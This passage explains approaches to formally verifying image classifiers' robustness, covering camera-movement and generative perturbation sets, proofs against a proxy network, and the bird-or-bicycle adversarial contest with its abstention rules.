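One response is to describe more realistic changes. MetaRoom, a set of competition problems, covers small camera movements in indoor scenes. Its makers calculated the lowest and highest value that each pixel in a scene can take as the camera moves, and the verifier has to prove that the label stays the same for all pictures within those limits. The movements are tiny, with shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees. The limits also allow combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce, so the problem is harder than it would be for the camera movements alone.

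Another approach uses a generative network g to describe the changes. The verifier checks all images g(x₀, z), where x₀ is the original and z is a short list of numbers that controls the change. In one set of problems, g slants handwritten digits. A small region of z can produce large, coordinated pixel changes, which the usual limit on pixel changes would exclude. But the proof covers only the images that g can produce, and it assumes that people would still read each one as the original digit.

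Verification can also cover all inputs rather than a chosen set of pictures. Cordeiro and colleagues describe properties of this kind, including one that requires a network's answers to be stable everywhere except near the boundary between classes, where its confidence is low. Proving this property would not show that the labels are right, because a network that confidently labels every picture a cat would also satisfy it.

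To prove that the labels are right, researchers could train a network ĥ to predict people's answers, substitute it for h, and prove that f(x) = ĥ(x) throughout some region. Verifiers can already compare two networks in this way, at least when the networks are small. The competition includes problems in which one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the request. If the second network is wrong, the proof can succeed even when the pictures show the vehicle at some other distance.

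The same difficulty applies to ĥ. If a proof shows that f always matches ĥ, then f agrees with people exactly where ĥ does, and ĥ is also a classifier trained on human answers. The proof could still be useful if people had tested ĥ much more thoroughly than f, because the average agreement they measured for ĥ would also apply to f. But the proof can establish that f matches people on every unambiguous input only if ĥ does, and showing this for ĥ is the original problem again.

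### Letting the model abstain

A model that can decline to answer has an easier task. It no longer has to give people's answer to every unambiguous picture, only to avoid contradicting it:

f(x) = h(x) or f(x) = "abstain", for every unambiguous x.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* proposed the bird-or-bicycle contest described earlier. Defenders would submit models that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers would receive the full code and weights. Attackers could submit any picture, with no limit on how it differed from existing ones. A single picture would break a defence if every human judge agreed on what it showed and the model confidently gave the other label. Half of the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days.

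The judges' criteria required at least three people to be certain that the picture showed one object and not the other. The object had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and drawings and toys did not count. These rules prevented most disputes about ambiguity, but they also excluded many pictures that people would name without hesitation, so a winning model could still have called a drawing of a bird a bicycle.

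A model could otherwise have won by always abstaining, so the organisers required it to classify at least 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. This rule excludes the easiest way to get a proof, which is to write a program that answers only when a picture is within 8/255 of one that people have already labelled. If people's answers don't change within those small regions, its answers will never differ from theirs. But it would abstain on almost every new photograph and fail the 80 per cent test. To pass, a model has to recognise birds and bicycles in pictures that nobody has labelled, and the proof doesn't cover those pictures.

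Abstaining also has drawbacks that the contest did not measure. The rules allowed a model to abstain on every picture from an attacker. In a car or a hospital, an attacker who can make a model abstain at will can still cause delay or force a person to take over.

The contest was to begin only after models could reliably withstand three fixed attacks in a warm-up. The organisers warned that a model could do well in the warm-up without being robust. They gave the example of a model that defeats two of the attacks just by adding noise to the picture and rounding its scores to 0 or 1. They do not seem to have announced a winner of the main prize. The rules did not require a proof, so a win would have shown only that attackers found no confident mistake in 90 days.
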